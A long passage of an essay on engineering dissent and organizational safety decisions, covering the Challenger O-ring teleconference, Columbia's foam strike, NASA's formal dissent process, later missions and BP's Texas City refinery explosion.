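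Mulloy disagreed with their reasoning. He argued that NASA had known since 1982 that it might be relying on one ring, and that nothing in the charts showed this ring would fail. Rings had sealed in two bench tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint. No launch rule mentioned joint temperature, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. Thiokol was proposing such a rule on the eve of a launch, and under it the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

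At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Utah team muted its line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he realized nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Mason quietly asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching and did not poll the engineers.

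In Florida, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but he understood that the motor was qualified only for 40°F and above. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool in a few hours even if the air were 100 below zero. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

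Mulloy and Hardy gave a different account of McDonald's role, testifying that just before the break he urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took the remark as an argument for launching.

Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and read out Thiokol's new position. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, that the primary O-ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. He recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later wrote that he was too upset to remember the question.

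Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich. They discussed the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in high seas, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been resolved. Lucas was not in the launch chain of command. The three officials who were (Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas, and head of space flight Jesse Moore) all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that if he had heard about the 53-degree limit, "we wouldn't have launched".

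That morning a crew checking the pad for ice measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster. No launch rule covered surface temperature, so they did not report it. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at an estimated 31°F. The seals failed in the joint between the two lowest segments of the right-hand booster.

### What the flight records showed

During the teleconference, the participants compared only the flights on which the O-rings had been damaged. Seven earlier flights had damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures look fairly evenly spread, which seems to support Mulloy's claim that damage happened in both warm and cold weather.

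But this leaves out the flights without damage, which show how often the joints were undamaged at each temperature. The Rogers Commission included those flights and got a very different result.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If the seven damaged flights were spread at random among the 24, regardless of temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights had damage would be about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the commission could see the data when it chose where to divide warm from cold. The 20 warm flights also include one whose boosters sank, so nobody knows the condition of its O-rings.

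The higher test pressure does not explain the pattern. All four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure on the field joints, but so did 11 warm flights, and only two of those 11 had damage.

The choice of which joints to count matters more. If we include the nozzle joints, 10 of the 19 warm flights with recovered boosters had O-rings marked by heat or gas, and the worst case of all came at 75°F. Damage in warm weather would have seemed normal to somebody who thought of the damage in all the joints as a single O-ring problem.

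The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) later estimated how likely the joints were to fail. They fitted a curve relating temperature to damage on the 23 earlier flights with known results, then estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. At 31°F, they put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. The University of Waterloo uses the opening of their article to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

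By those figures, launching that morning added about 11 percentage points of risk. If one should stop when the expected loss exceeds the cost of stopping, the launch made sense only if waiting for warmer weather would have cost more than about a ninth of the value of the shuttle and its crew. The estimate is shaky because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, but the added risk would have to be many times smaller to justify refusing a short delay.

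### Feynman on engineers' and managers' estimates

Nobody on the teleconference gave a probability of disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, asked NASA staff for such numbers afterwards. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

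The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. A safety officer reviewed almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. Managers replied that these rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

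Engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 for the shuttle's main engines, while engineers at the company that built them estimated 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also attacked the claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three". The claim rested on the fact that gas had burned only a third of the way to the point of failure. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. The damage to the O-rings varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so the erosion could have been three times as deep on the next flight.

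### The view that managers knew and gambled

Many accounts claim that managers understood the danger and took a chance. The Rogers Commission came close to this view, though it did not accuse anybody of knowingly risking the crew's lives. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Feynman compared the earlier decisions to fly despite damage to the O-rings to Russian roulette.

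Thiokol had commercial reasons to please NASA. Its contract was coming up for renewal, and NASA was asking other companies for preliminary proposals to make the same motors. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that the company might lose the work to a competitor if it did not fix the joint. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the contract allowed bonuses of up to 14 percent of its value for low cost and timely delivery, but no more than 1 percent for safety. Mason denied that Marshall's criticism had much effect on him, but the timing makes this hard to accept, since the customer had objected to Thiokol's first recommendation and nobody produced new flight data during the break.

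It is less plausible that the managers knowingly accepted a serious chance of disaster. Losing a shuttle would hurt Thiokol and Marshall far more than a delay, and Thiokol's contract carried a large penalty for a failed mission. NASA had postponed this launch a day earlier because of wind. Hardy said in front of everyone that he would not launch if Thiokol objected, which would be odd if he meant to launch regardless.

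The gambling theory also doesn't explain the engineers' behaviour before that night. Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal circumstances, because he expected the secondary ring to work early in the ignition. Engineers certified each flight, so if the managers were gambling in 1985, those engineers were too.

### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

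Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) makes the most thorough case against the gambling theory. Vaughan spent years reading NASA's documents and interviews, and at first expected to find misconduct. Mulloy's six waivers looked like a clear example, but she learned that waivers were a standard procedure requiring a technical reason and a signature, and that managers had followed the rules. The managers had also discussed O-ring damage at one review after another, which people don't usually do with a problem they want to hide.

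Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually redefined the damage as acceptable, which she called the normalization of deviance. She described a repeated sequence in which a sign of danger appeared, staff formally acknowledged and studied it, they decided the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew. The erosion of February 1984 was followed by a problem report, the calculation that 0.095 inches was more than 0.090, and a safe flight, which became evidence for accepting the next case. By late 1985 Mulloy was describing soot and erosion to headquarters as within previous experience. He later explained that since NASA expected erosion, it no longer counted as an anomaly.

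Each step looked reasonable to the people taking it because the signals were confusing. Flights with O-ring damage alternated with flights without it. The cold of January 1985 seemed like a freak event that would not recur soon. Later that year, damage was so frequent that it became routine.

Others did not notice the drift because of what Vaughan called structural secrecy. NASA reviewed each launch at several levels, and each level heard a shorter presentation than the one below, so the 18-page analysis became one page that did not mention cold. On the night before the launch, Mulloy and Hardy could not hear the argument at Thiokol because the line was on mute. They heard only that the company had reconsidered and changed its advice. Lucas said he would have objected had he known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously against flying.

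In Vaughan's account, production pressure also contributed, mainly by shaping what people considered normal. NASA had declared the shuttle operational after four flights and planned its reviews, budgets and contracts accordingly. The schedule already influenced how much evidence staff wanted before stopping a launch, so they did not have to weigh the schedule against the crew's lives each time.

The history of Marshall largely supports her. In *The Challenger Accident*, managers insist they had studied the joint and believed it was safe. Some of these claims come from people defending their reputations after seven deaths, but managers expressed the same confidence in documents written before the accident. Marshall also devoted little staff or money to the joint, as one would expect if its managers were not worried. Mulloy later called accepting the damage of April 1985 a fatal error.

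Normalization explains the 24 earlier flights better than it explains the last one. Managers had justified flying with damage because it stayed within their experience, but 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, so by their own standard the cold should have counted as new. The engineers had spent years in the same culture and still recognized the danger. Vaughan answers that the culture shaped the argument as well. NASA required numbers in its reviews, and Boisjoly had only a judgment based on soot he had seen. Thiokol had also called the effect of cold acceptable a year earlier, so its sudden 53-degree limit looked inconsistent. That explains why Marshall was unconvinced, but it does not fully explain why Lund gave in when Hardy had promised to accept a refusal.

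### Tufte and the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on graphics, put much of the blame on the engineers' presentation in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, a chapter of his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*. He accepted that they were right about the danger of the cold but thought they had failed to show it, because none of their charts plotted temperature against damage for all the flights. Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* recounts that he also criticized a display that ordered the flights by date instead of temperature and surrounded the data with drawings of rockets.

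Tufte drew the graph he thought the engineers should have shown. It plots each flight's damage score against temperature, and the damage increases as the temperature falls. The graph also marks the forecast for launch day, 26 to 29°F, which was far colder than any previous flight and shows how far NASA was about to go beyond its experience.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that Tufte had misunderstood both the argument and the evidence. Boisjoly and his fellow engineers were worried about blow-by, but Tufte's score combined it with erosion, which has a different cause. Tufte also labelled his horizontal axis as joint temperature but marked a forecast of air temperature on it. Above all, that night the engineers did not have the O-ring temperatures for all the earlier flights. Robison and colleagues thought it was unethical to blame people for not graphing numbers they did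 not have.

The reply is right about the graph, and fair to engineers who had an afternoon to prepare. It is a weaker defense of NASA and Thiokol as organizations. Thiokol had calculated the O-ring temperature for the January 1985 flight, and could have done the same for the other flights at any time during the following year. The Rogers Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between cold and O-ring damage, and that neither organization had done one.

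A better chart might well have helped. The most damaging objection that night was that soot had also appeared at 75°F, and a count of all the flights would have answered it. But the engineers' charts had been good enough to persuade Lund and Kilminster to oppose the launch at first. Tufte's account does not explain why they changed their minds half an hour later with the same charts in front of them. The writer David Epstein, quoted in *Challenger*, an online essay about the data, draws almost the opposite lesson from Tufte's, that NASA relied too much on quantitative analysis and should have listened to an experienced engineer who could not put a number on his concern.

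### How the burden of proof was reversed

Lund explained his change of mind by testifying that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail and found none. Lund said he should have noticed that the roles had switched, but did not. Boisjoly also described the meeting as a complete reversal of the usual position before a flight.

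The engineers had good evidence of a high risk, but Marshall was asking for something closer to certainty that the seals would fail in the cold. Feynman showed the commission that this standard was impossible to meet. He pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints had held, so a prediction that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

According to the gambling theory, an important customer used the reversal to apply pressure. That fits Hardy's remark that he was "appalled", but not his promise to respect Thiokol's decision or Lund's admission that he had not noticed the change. Tufte takes the reversal for granted. He asks how the engineers could have proved their case, but not why they had to.

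Vaughan's account explains the decision better. NASA had certified the boosters for this flight on 15 January, and after two years of accepted damage everybody treated the joint as safe unless something new turned up. Mulloy and Boisjoly both applied the ordinary principle that whoever wants a change must defend it, but they disagreed about what counted as the change. Mulloy saw the 53-degree limit as a new rule that its proposers had to justify, while Boisjoly saw launching at 31°F as the new step and thought the people who wanted to take it had to show that it was safe.

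NASA's procedures supported Boisjoly's position, because they were meant to establish that each part was ready to fly. If Mulloy had needed to show that the joint would seal at 31°F, he would have had very little evidence. His two tests at 30°F had not used a real joint, and the coldest full-scale firing he knew of was at 40°F, with putty that workers had smoothed by hand.

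## Columbia, 2003, and how NASA has handled formal dissent since

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the 16-day flight, engineers had asked for photographs of a wing they thought might be damaged, but managers stopped the effort to get them. NASA later gave its engineers authority separate from that of program managers and a formal right to object.

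### The foam strike

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, breaking a hole in a heat-resistant panel of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) on the wing's front edge. The hole did no harm in orbit, but during re-entry hot air poured through it and melted the wing's aluminum structure, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains.

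The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it. But the left bipod ramp, the part of the tank that shed the foam that struck Columbia, had lost foam on about a tenth of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Because tiles needed regular repair anyway, managers came to treat foam damage as a maintenance cost. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece struck one of the boosters. Managers gave this event a lower classification than earlier losses from the ramp, and let the deadline for a fix slip until after Columbia had flown. The board recognized in these decisions the normalization of deviance that Vaughan had described in the Challenger case.

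### Three requests for images

Film reviewers saw on 17 January that foam had struck Columbia, but none of their cameras had a clear view of where it hit. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. This was the first of three such requests, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*.

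The second request for images came on 21 January from Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, the shuttle's main contractor. White's employees were worried, so he called Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center. Austin phoned a Defense Department office to ask what getting them would involve.

Those employees belonged to the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers analyzing the strike. The team met the same day and agreed that it needed pictures. Its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate, that without them the answers could range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The team had had little contact with the managers running the mission, so it sent the request through Rocha's department. Partly for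 that reason, those managers later regarded the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

On the morning of 22 January, Hale asked a Defense Department representative to start planning, and US Strategic Command began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and all said they had none. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. Ham ended the effort, and NASA's liaison officer phoned Strategic Command at 8:30 a.m. to cancel, within 90 minutes of the first call.

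Ham was concerned that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt science experiments. Notes from the time also record her saying that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Managers had not studied what the crew could do about a damaged wing, although Rocha's email had suggested some changes to the re-entry. If nothing could have been done, that would have been a good reason not to take the photograph, because it could not have changed any decision. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the images might be, and nobody asked what they would cost.

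The engineers thought Ham had refused their request, but she was partly reacting to Page's earlier one. A manager told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that only a "mandatory need" would justify images. When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. To establish such a need, the team had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged, which it couldn't do without the images. The burden of proof had shifted to the people who were worried, as it had on the night before Challenger's launch.

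Rocha then wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and cited the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected managers to refuse again unless he had definitive data. Conte and a colleague raised the request anyway with flight director Leroy Cain, who made inquiries and declared it "a dead issue".

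Rocha's unsent email is the best-known document from the flight, but he had already reported the danger to his superiors in writing. Sending the email would have mattered mainly because in it he asked to talk with the head of engineering before Friday's Mission Management Team meeting. Ham might then have learned who wanted the pictures.

### Crater and the slide

Without pictures, the team had to calculate the damage. Boeing analysts used Crater, a formula that takes the size, speed and angle of a piece of debris and predicts how deeply it will penetrate a tile. NASA normally used Crater before launch, for small debris such as ice. The formula's test data came from pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The team estimated the foam at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The board later revised that ratio to about 400.

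Crater predicted that the foam would have gone deeper than the full thickness of a tile, exposing the metal underneath. The team discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were correct, but nobody had checked whether they held for debris hundreds of times larger.

The analysis of the RCC panels was weaker still. Analysts used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice, though some engineers were uneasy about this. The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and doubted it suited the task. He did not consult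 more experienced colleagues in California.

On 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds as if the real damage would be milder than predicted. The comparison of 1,920 with 3 cubic inches was in the last line. Tufte, who had criticized the Challenger engineers' charts, suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed his suggestion.

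McCormack's briefing lasted 40 minutes. An hour after it began, he joined the Mission Management Team's meeting, where he summarized it in about three minutes without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but added that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham replied, "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage", and asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes omitted the discussion.

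The slide and the summary made the analysis sound more certain than it was, but the team itself had found no threat to the flight. After talking to Boeing's analysts on 26 January, Rocha wrote to his managers that he agreed. The next day a group of engineers at Johnson confirmed this view, although most still wanted pictures. A clearer slide would have helped only if it had led a manager to ask how anyone could trust the result without pictures.

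Managers had reason to ask about foam damage. On 21 January Ham called the argument for flying after October's foam strike "lousy". The next day she emailed colleagues to ask whether they could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the shuttle. Austin began his reply with "NO" and listed the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels among the most critical areas. The board thought Ham was already focused on the next mission, due in about a month, because a serious foam problem would have delayed it and perhaps the space station too.

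Managers were under production pressure, but there is little sign that they thought they were risking the crew's lives. A flight director told Columbia's commander about the foam strike only in case a reporter asked about it, and wrote that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### Challenger's lessons and the waivers

Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia case. The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the earlier disaster. NASA had set up a safety office at headquarters after 1986, but later cut safety staff and handed more work to contractors. The remaining safety staff depended on the shuttle program for funding. Some attended the meetings about the foam, where they listened and agreed. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, heard about the possible request for images and deferred to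 the shuttle's managers.

The board consulted Vaughan and largely adopted her explanation. It rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows the next shot may kill, while NASA staff had judged each flight safe. It also found one important difference between the accidents. Engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but investigators found nothing similar about the foam before Columbia's flight.

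NASA had also learned less from Challenger than some outsiders had. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had taught the lessons of that accident to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996, but NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

The board's figures on waivers show how many known weaknesses NASA had accepted. The shuttle had 4,222 items in the most critical category, where a failcould destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or about 77 percent. NASA issued a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and spacecraft have many such parts, so the number alone does not show recklessness. The age of the waivers is more worrying. Nobody had reviewed over 36 percent of them in ten years, so more than 1,100 rested on what people had known a decade earlier.

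### Technical authority and the right to dissent

The board wanted an independent technical authority, an engineering office that would set technical requirements and decide on waivers without being responsible for cost or schedule. Its models included the Navy's reactor program and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches that Aerospace had checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two groups also differed in their rockets, customers and budgets.

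NASA set up three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which its governance handbook describes (NASA, 2020; last revised December 2023). Programs do not control the authorities' funding, and their power comes from the NASA administrator through the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief health officer. They rule on requests to waive technical requirements. But the program manager, who must also weigh cost and schedule, still has final responsibility for a mission's safety and success.

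Staff can also file a formal dissent, an objection that managers must record and answer. It works as follows:

1. The person who disagrees asks for the dissent to go on record.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons.
3. They present these together to the next level of management.
4. If the dissenter is still dissatisfied, he or she can appeal level by level, as far as the administrator.

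A manager who overrules a dissent must explain the decision to the person who raised it, which comes close to requiring managers to consider a warning before rejecting it.

NASA sets a high bar for formal dissent. In training slides called *Dissenting Opinion Process*, it told staff that a dissent "is a big deal!" and that thinking another option would be better was not enough to justify one.

These rules would have helped Rocha by requiring him and Ham to agree on the facts, so she would have learned that the team analyzing the strike wanted the pictures. But Rocha would still have had to start the process, and someone reluctant to jump the chain of command might also be reluctant to start something NASA calls a big deal. He would also have had to start it before 26 January, when he accepted the official conclusion.

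### STS-121: two "no-go" votes

In June 2006 NASA was preparing Discovery for STS-121, a flight to the space station. Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR that about 20 senior officials voted on whether to launch, and two voted no: Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle's managers over Columbia.

Both were worried about the ice-frost ramps, 37 pieces of foam on the tank, each weighing about a pound and a half. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes an engineering group from three NASA centers that shared their concern and warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". According to Spaceflight Now, NASA had never before launched a shuttle with a system it formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

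Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. He had to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he said openly that NASA would have to take "some programmatic risks". He also argued that the danger was to the vehicle and not the crew, because the astronauts could wait on the station if the shuttle was damaged. O'Connor and Scolese accepted this. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) describes their handwritten notes on the flight certificate, in which they said that they did not oppose Griffin's decision.

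It was not clear that waiting for a better ramp would help. When engineers tested a redesigned one in a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off, while the old design lost only a little foam, Spaceflight Now reported. But the engineers could not explain why the old ramps shed so little, and could not rule out that they would shed larger pieces.

Griffin overruled the objection after considering it. He knew who objected and why, and gave reasons that others could check. The schedule influenced him, as it had influenced managers in 2003, but he acknowledged this. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The following March, Scolese signed NASA's new rules for managing spaceflight projects (NASA, 2007), which included the dissent procedure.

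O'Connor and Scolese had advantages most dissenters lack. They ran their own offices, had a formal vote and could speak directly to the administrator. Their case shows that NASA could hear an objection from senior officials, but it is much weaker evidence that an engineer in Rocha's position would have done any better.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, on a test flight that was supposed to last eight to 14 days. Thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule lost some of its ability to maneuver. The astronauts came home in March 2025 on a different spacecraft.

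In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of Starliner's crewed flight test. Ex Terra JSC's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* carries the agency's summary, which lists "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns" alongside hardware failures and gaps in testing. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) says investigators also described poor communication and unprofessional conduct. Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order of mishap* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, told reporters the most troubling failure was "decision-making in leadership".

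NASA's written dissent procedure was by then 17 years old. Such a procedure requires some trust, because people who disagree have to meet and agree on the facts. That is difficult if they do not share information or treat each other with respect.

NASA also waited until it published the report to declare the Boeing flight a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. Isaacman said it should have done so at the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026). Managers had similarly given the foam strike of October 2002 a lower status than it deserved. Isaacman joined NASA after the flight, so he was criticizing other people's decisions, which is easier than criticizing one's own. Still, NASA published the findings and accepted them as final.

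### Artemis II

The Orion capsule's heat shield is meant to char and wear away slowly during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, pieces of charred material broke off in more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general, its internal auditor, warned in May 2024 that a repeat "could lead to the loss of the vehicle or crew". Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places* quotes the warning.

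When that warning appeared, engineers were already studying the problem and considering a modified shield or a different path through the atmosphere, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). They ran heating tests and concluded that gas had built up inside the material until it cracked. Areas that let gas escape more easily had not lost char in the same way. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* says NASA put much of the blame on Artemis I's "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and then descends again.

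NASA kept the heat shield for Artemis II and shortened the re-entry path. The capsule covered about 1,700 nautical miles during re-entry instead of 2,300, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026). Some people still doubted that the shield was safe. Orion landed in the Pacific on 10 April 2026 with its four astronauts unharmed. The commander, Reid Wiseman, noticed a little char loss near the shield's edge. In its first assessment, NASA said the shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", according to Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?* NASA planned a more detailed inspection.

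NASA acted on the inspector general's warning by looking for a cause and changing the flight. The safe landing does not show that the warning was wrong, because the inspector general had warned about repeating Artemis I, which NASA avoided.

### What a safe flight proves

A single safe flight is very weak evidence about whether the people who objected were right. Suppose the objectors think the chance of losing a spacecraft is 1 in 50, managers think it is 1 in 1,000, and an outsider considers both figures equally likely. The objectors would then put the chance of a safe flight at 98 percent and the managers at 99.9 percent. Because these figures are so close, one safe flight should lower the outsider's probability that the objectors are right only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. It would take about 114 safe flights in a row to lower it to 10 percent.

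Columbia's managers had a record almost that long. The argument for flying that Ham called lousy relied partly on 112 flights without dangerous foam damage. Like the dam's forty winters, that record was weak evidence of safety, because at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the shuttle would still have had about a one-in-three chance of surviving all 112. The relevant record was also much shorter, because most of those flights had probably not lost a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp.

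A safe flight can make the next decision worse. After the foam strike of October 2002, NASA flew one more mission without serious trouble. Nobody mentioned the October strike at the readiness review for Columbia's last flight.

Measurements of how the hardware performed are better evidence about a warning than the crew's survival. An engineer who expected Artemis II's shield to lose large pieces of char on the new path should be less confident after seeing that it lost very little. That evidence applies only to a similar shield on a similar path, but it distinguishes between the two sides' predictions, which a safe landing barely does. Likewise, the amount of foam that came off the ramps on STS-121 tested O'Connor and Scolese's concern better than Discovery's return did.

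NASA could use its dissent records to learn how often formal objections turn out to be right, if engineers later checked what each dissenter had predicted. A file of every formal dissent could provide this base rate where histories of disasters cannot, because it would include the false alarms and the objections that led managers to fix something before it failed.

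## Texas City, the GM ignition switch and Fukushima, 2005 to 2014

People cannot formally dissent about a danger they have not recognized, and it is harder to recognize if their organization does not measure it or has no plain word for it. BP's managers judged the safety of a Texas refinery by a measure that had little to do with the risk of explosions. Staff at General Motors (GM) described a deadly fault as an inconvenience. Engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, did produce a clear numerical estimate of the danger, but an executive sent it for further study.

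### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that made ingredients for high-octane gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had not gone off.

The liquid spilled over the top of the tower and through relief valves into a drum with an open stack, a design from the 1950s. It shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum, and injured another 180 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

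BP's managers had known for years that the Texas City refinery was in bad shape. In 2002 a new director ordered a study, which found more than 80 leaks of oil and gas in two years and raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". A second study attributed the refinery's condition to maintenance spending, which had fallen by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. BP took over the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco and promptly told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target.

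BP's auditors reported in 2003 that the Texas City refinery and its equipment were in poor condition. In March 2004 a pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire, and the company's own investigators wrote that "bad news is not encouraged". Three workers died in other accidents that year. In November managers showed the site's supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work", along with photographs of the 23 people killed there since 1974.

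The head of the refinery then hired a consulting firm, the Telos Group, to find out the "brutal facts" about its safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and reported in January 2005 that there was "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. The consultants suggested this was because an injury counted against the current manager, whereas neglected equipment might not fail until "someone else's watch". The refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could reasonably expect to be gone by then.

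The head of the refinery accepted these findings. On 20 February the site's safety manager wrote in an email, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening". The safety department's plan of 15 March listed the risk that the refinery would kill someone within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the tower overflowed, the head of the refinery summarized the Telos report for supervisors and told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

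### What the injury rate left out

Texas City's safety record may have been the best ever by BP's measure, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. Most such injuries come from falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow.

Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year, a rate of 1 per 100 workers. Managers improve the handrails and enforce the rules on ladders, and injuries drop to 15 a year, a rate of 0.75. Meanwhile they postpone repairs, and the annual chance of a major explosion rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The refinery is now far more dangerous, but in 19 years out of 20 there will be no major explosion, and managers will see only the lower injury rate.

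BP had better information, because it counted how often oil, gas or chemicals escaped from equipment. After the explosion, it set up an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) gives the count for Texas City as 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. BP did not use these figures in managers' performance contracts, and before the explosion few people in the company saw their importance.

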